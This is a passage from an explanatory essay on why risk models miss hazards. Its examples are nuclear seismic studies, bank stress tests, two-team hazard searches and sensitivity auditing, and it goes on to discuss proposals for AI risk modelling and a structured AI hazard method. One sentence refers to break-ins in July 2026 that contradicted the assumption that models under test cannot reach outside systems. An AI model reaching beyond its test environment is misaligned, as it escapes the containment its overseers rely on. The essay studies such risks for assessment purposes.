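A sponsor may keep more influence where it commissions a study of its own plant. PG&E, which owns California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, presents seismic studies of the surrounding area on its website as the work of the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), but the committee only wrote the procedure for them. *Opening Testimony of Dr. Peter Bird* (2024) describes the geophysicist presenting results at a 2012 workshop that PG&E sponsored and a consulting firm ran. Presenting results does not give an outside scientist a say in the weights under the procedure. The Committee to Bridge the Gap objected in its *Written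 Statement* (2022) that PG&E's changes of method had "dramatically reduced" the estimated shaking at the plant and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had largely accepted them. The group is a critic of PG&E, and better methods can also lower an estimate.

The procedure was designed to handle disagreements about a hazard already chosen for study, so an earthquake study can follow every step without considering whether the river beside the plant could flood it. The National Academies' *Summary and Conclusions*, a review of the committee's report, describes the report's central theme as how to obtain and combine expert opinion.

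### When the regulator writes the scenario

Regulators can prevent a bank from leaving a recession out of its risk model by specifying the recession themselves. In a stress test, the regulator describes a severe downturn, including how far house prices fall and unemployment rises. Analysts use data on the bank's loans to estimate its losses in that downturn, then compare the capital it would have left with a minimum. In the United States, the Federal Reserve makes this estimate with its own models. In the European Union, banks mostly use their own models under common rules.

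Banks can still influence the result of a stress test when the regulator sets the scenario. The economists Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs compared the European tests of 2014 and 2016 and found that changes to banks' models lowered projected losses most at the banks whose losses would otherwise have risen most under the new scenario. As with the German banks' low default estimates, the banks used discretion that the rules left to them.

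The regulator can also choose the wrong scenario. In July 2010, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed a European stress test, and four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The test assumed that governments would not default on bonds that banks planned to keep. European governments had a stake in that assumption because they were trying to persuade investors that none of them would default.

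Habit may better explain a gap in the 2022 American stress test. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario had interest rates falling, as they usually do in a recession. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rising rates cut the value of its bonds. The bank was not yet part of the test, but even if it had been, the scenario would not have exposed this weakness.

Publishing scenarios and models in advance would let outsiders notice such gaps. It would also let banks argue against the scenarios in which they do badly and adjust their business to the test. The Federal Reserve proposed more advance disclosure and public comment in October 2025, after banking groups sued it over the secrecy of its tests.

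### Searching for hazards twice

Another check is to have two teams list a plant's hazards separately, without seeing each other's work. The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how much both teams missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches:

total number ≈ (first team's hazards × second team's hazards) ÷ hazards found by both

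If one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50. Together the teams have found 46, so about four are probably missing from both lists.

The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Two teams of mechanical engineers might find the same pump failures and both miss the risk of flooding from a river. Because their lists would overlap almost completely, the formula would wrongly imply that they had found nearly every hazard. Adding a hydrologist to one team would help more than adding a third team of mechanical engineers.

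All seven ASSURANCE teams included the major accidents in their separate hazard lists. This is encouraging for well-understood equipment, although comparing the lists could not reveal a hazard that every team had missed. Using two teams to search separately works only if the owner does not control both teams' instructions. If both contracts cover only equipment failures, neither team will report a flood hazard. The owner could also drop a hazard when merging the two lists, so somebody independent should keep the originals and a record of every deletion.

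### Auditing the assumptions

Analysts often test a model through sensitivity analysis, which means changing the model's numbers and seeing how the result responds. This cannot test an event that the model leaves out. Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in sensitivity analysis, and his colleagues proposed a broader check called sensitivity auditing. The auditor first asks who commissioned the model, what they want to use it for and whether it answers the right question. The auditor then looks for unstated assumptions, checks whether anyone has exaggerated or played down the uncertainty, and tests the assumptions that could change the conclusion. The results and reasoning must be open to people outside the project.

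Saltelli and colleagues have applied this approach to published models in several fields. Case studies like these show that an auditor can find questionable assumptions, but not how many the auditor misses or whether auditing leads to better decisions.

Auditors can also rate how well founded each assumption is. Experts give it scores for its plausibility, for agreement among specialists and for how far a lack of time or money determined it. Some versions also ask whether the analyst's own interests could have influenced the choice. Combining these ratings with each assumption's effect on the result shows where to look first. For the hypothetical chemical plant, the comparison might look like this:

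| Assumption | Support | Effect on the estimate if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps fail once in ten years | Good: the plant's own records | 1.8 times higher if they fail twice as often |
| The two safeguards fail independently | Weak: nobody has examined shared causes | 11 times higher if a tenth of failures have a common cause |
| Flooding can be ignored | None: nobody has studied the river | 78 times higher if the flood occurs as described earlier |

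The third row appears only if someone recognises that leaving out floods is an assumption. An interested party could also submit a long list of harmless assumptions to take up the auditors' time, or recruit raters who share its view of what is plausible.

NUREG-1855, the American nuclear guidance on uncertainty, makes checking for known omissions a formal step. The analyst compares what the decision requires the model to cover with what it does cover. For each gap, the analyst can show that the missing item doesn't affect the decision, calculate a pessimistic upper limit for it, or add it to the model. Another option is to change the proposal so that the gap no longer matters.

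In the pessimistic calculation for the chemical plant, the analyst could assume that every flood causes a release. A flood once in 500 years would then add 0.002 releases a year, 200 times the regulator's limit of one in 100,000, so the analyst would have to model flooding properly. If the owner's hydrologist estimated one flood in ten million years, the analyst could use the same calculation to dismiss flooding, and the dispute would then be about the hydrologist's estimate.

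Such requirements can change results, as the NRC's 1991 request for studies of fires and earthquakes did. But the NRC had already named those hazards, so they were much easier to check than an unknown hazard would be.

### What the AI workshop proposed

AI risk modellers have no agreed list of hazards comparable to a list of fires, floods and earthquakes. According to Jackson and colleagues, who drew partly on their workshop of 22 experts, no objective criterion exists for deciding when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has detailed catalogues of attacks. The workshop suggested that many current methods give only lower bounds on risk. If so, those methods can show that an AI system is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe.

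Many participants expected the field to need several risk models side by side. If models with different structures give similar results, confidence in those results increases. If the results differ, modellers can look for the assumption responsible. Jackson and colleagues add that two models may give different estimates of the total damage and still rank safeguards in the same order, which may be enough to decide where to spend money.

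Weather forecasters can weight rival models by how well each has predicted past weather. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, so someone would have to choose the weights by judgment, as in the earthquake studies. Teams can also agree because they used the same method or left out the same things, which may be why the six ammonia teams ranked the accidents alike.

Participants also wanted modellers to keep a register of assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident they are in it. A much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack would then prompt a review before the next scheduled update. For example, the assumption that "models under test cannot reach outside systems" would have needed urgent review after the break-ins of July 2026, but the register would have helped only if someone had written that assumption down.

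Participants argued that, to reduce conflicts of interest, an organisation should not help a developer with its risk model and later audit it. Some wanted developers to build the first version and outsiders to challenge or extend it using independent information. This would use the developers' knowledge of their own systems, but it would let them choose the initial scenarios, which would make omissions harder for outsiders to notice.

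Jackson and colleagues list random assignment of evaluators as a subject for research. If a developer cannot choose its evaluator, the evaluator has less reason to be lenient in the hope of more work. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a similar idea with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own. In the experiment, auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because several rules changed together, random assignment may explain only part of the improvement. The experiment shows that such rules can make reporting more honest, but because the auditors measured a fixed list of pollutants, it does not show that the rules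 make a list more complete.

Secrecy also makes checking harder, because a detailed attack scenario could help an attacker. Workshop participants suggested giving different audiences different levels of detail. They thought a model's structure might often be more useful to outsiders than its exact parameters, and less sensitive. A developer could then let a wide group check which kinds of attack its model includes, while showing the probabilities only to trusted reviewers.

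### A systematic search for AI hazards

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a more structured way to build the list. The method starts with four categories: what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to, and which parts of society or nature it could affect. Assessors divide each category into narrower aspects, such as planning ability, knowledge of biology or internet access, and work through them one by one.

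The assessors imagine each aspect in turn at the highest level plausible for that system, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harms would become possible. They consider harm from success, such as breaking into computers, as well as harm from failure, such as misreading a safety instruction. More thorough versions also examine pairs of aspects, but the number of pairs grows quickly, and 30 aspects already make 435 pairs.

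The assessors then trace pathways forwards and backwards. For example, they might trace forwards from internet access to what a system could reach during a test, and backwards from a power cut to what an AI system would need to cause one. They place each pathway in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind their choice.

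This makes it harder to assess only the dangers that everyone already discusses. A developer that worked through "internet access" might have noticed that a cybersecurity test could itself cause harm, if its assessment covered tests. But the assessors define that scope at the outset, choose how thorough the assessment will be, and decide when they have examined enough scenarios for each aspect. The method therefore does not supply the objective criterion that the workshop found missing.

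So far, the evidence for the method consists of expert reviews and early testing of a spreadsheet. Reviewers particularly valued tracing pathways in both directions, but nobody has shown how many additional important hazards the method helps assessors find. Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, call the approach "robust and defensible". Wisakanto and colleagues themselves warn that assessors may fixate on the listed examples, that developers may restrict access to their systems, and that bad incentives could seriously reduce an assessment's quality.

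The method's summary shows the highest risk level among the pathways examined, so a long list of minor dangers cannot hide a serious one or inflate the total. But it can understate the total when risks add up. A hundred independent pathways, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, together have almost a one-in-ten chance of causing at least one. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the method keeps the highest well-justified estimate. This guards against complacency, but it gives an assessor who wants a high result more influence than one who wants a low result.

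### The price of a wider scope

A wider search will find more pathways that nobody knows how to quantify. Suppose reviewers of the chemical plant add 20 far-fetched causes of a release and give each a frequency of once in a million years, because nobody is willing to assign a lower one. The estimate rises from 1.3 to 3.3 releases in 100,000 years, and more than half of the new total comes from frequencies that are not based on any data.

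Wisakanto and colleagues accept less precision to gain breadth, arguing that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. That is a good reason to list a speculative pathway, but not to add its invented frequency to measured ones as if they were equally reliable. The plant's analysts could separately report 1.3 in 100,000 from the causes whose frequencies they can support and up to 2 in 100,000 from the others. Workshop participants were similarly concerned that, when data are poor, adding steps to a pathway can make a model look more accurate while making its result depend more on guesses.

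Thorough checking also takes time. An early expert study of volcanic hazards at Yucca Mountain took about two and a half years. The Department of Energy later completed similar studies in about a year each by using panels of only four or five experts and limiting the number of questions. AI developers release new models every few months, so a risk model could be out of date before such a panel finished.

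Outside reviewers have their own interests. A consultant may want the developer's next contract, a campaign group may rely on the danger to win support, and a regulator may worry more about being blamed for an accident than about the harm from delay. Workshop participants considered an international body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. But they noted that governments with an interest in low estimates had put pressure on that panel too. In a small field, even reviewers without a financial stake may be judging a method they helped to develop, or one that competes with their own.
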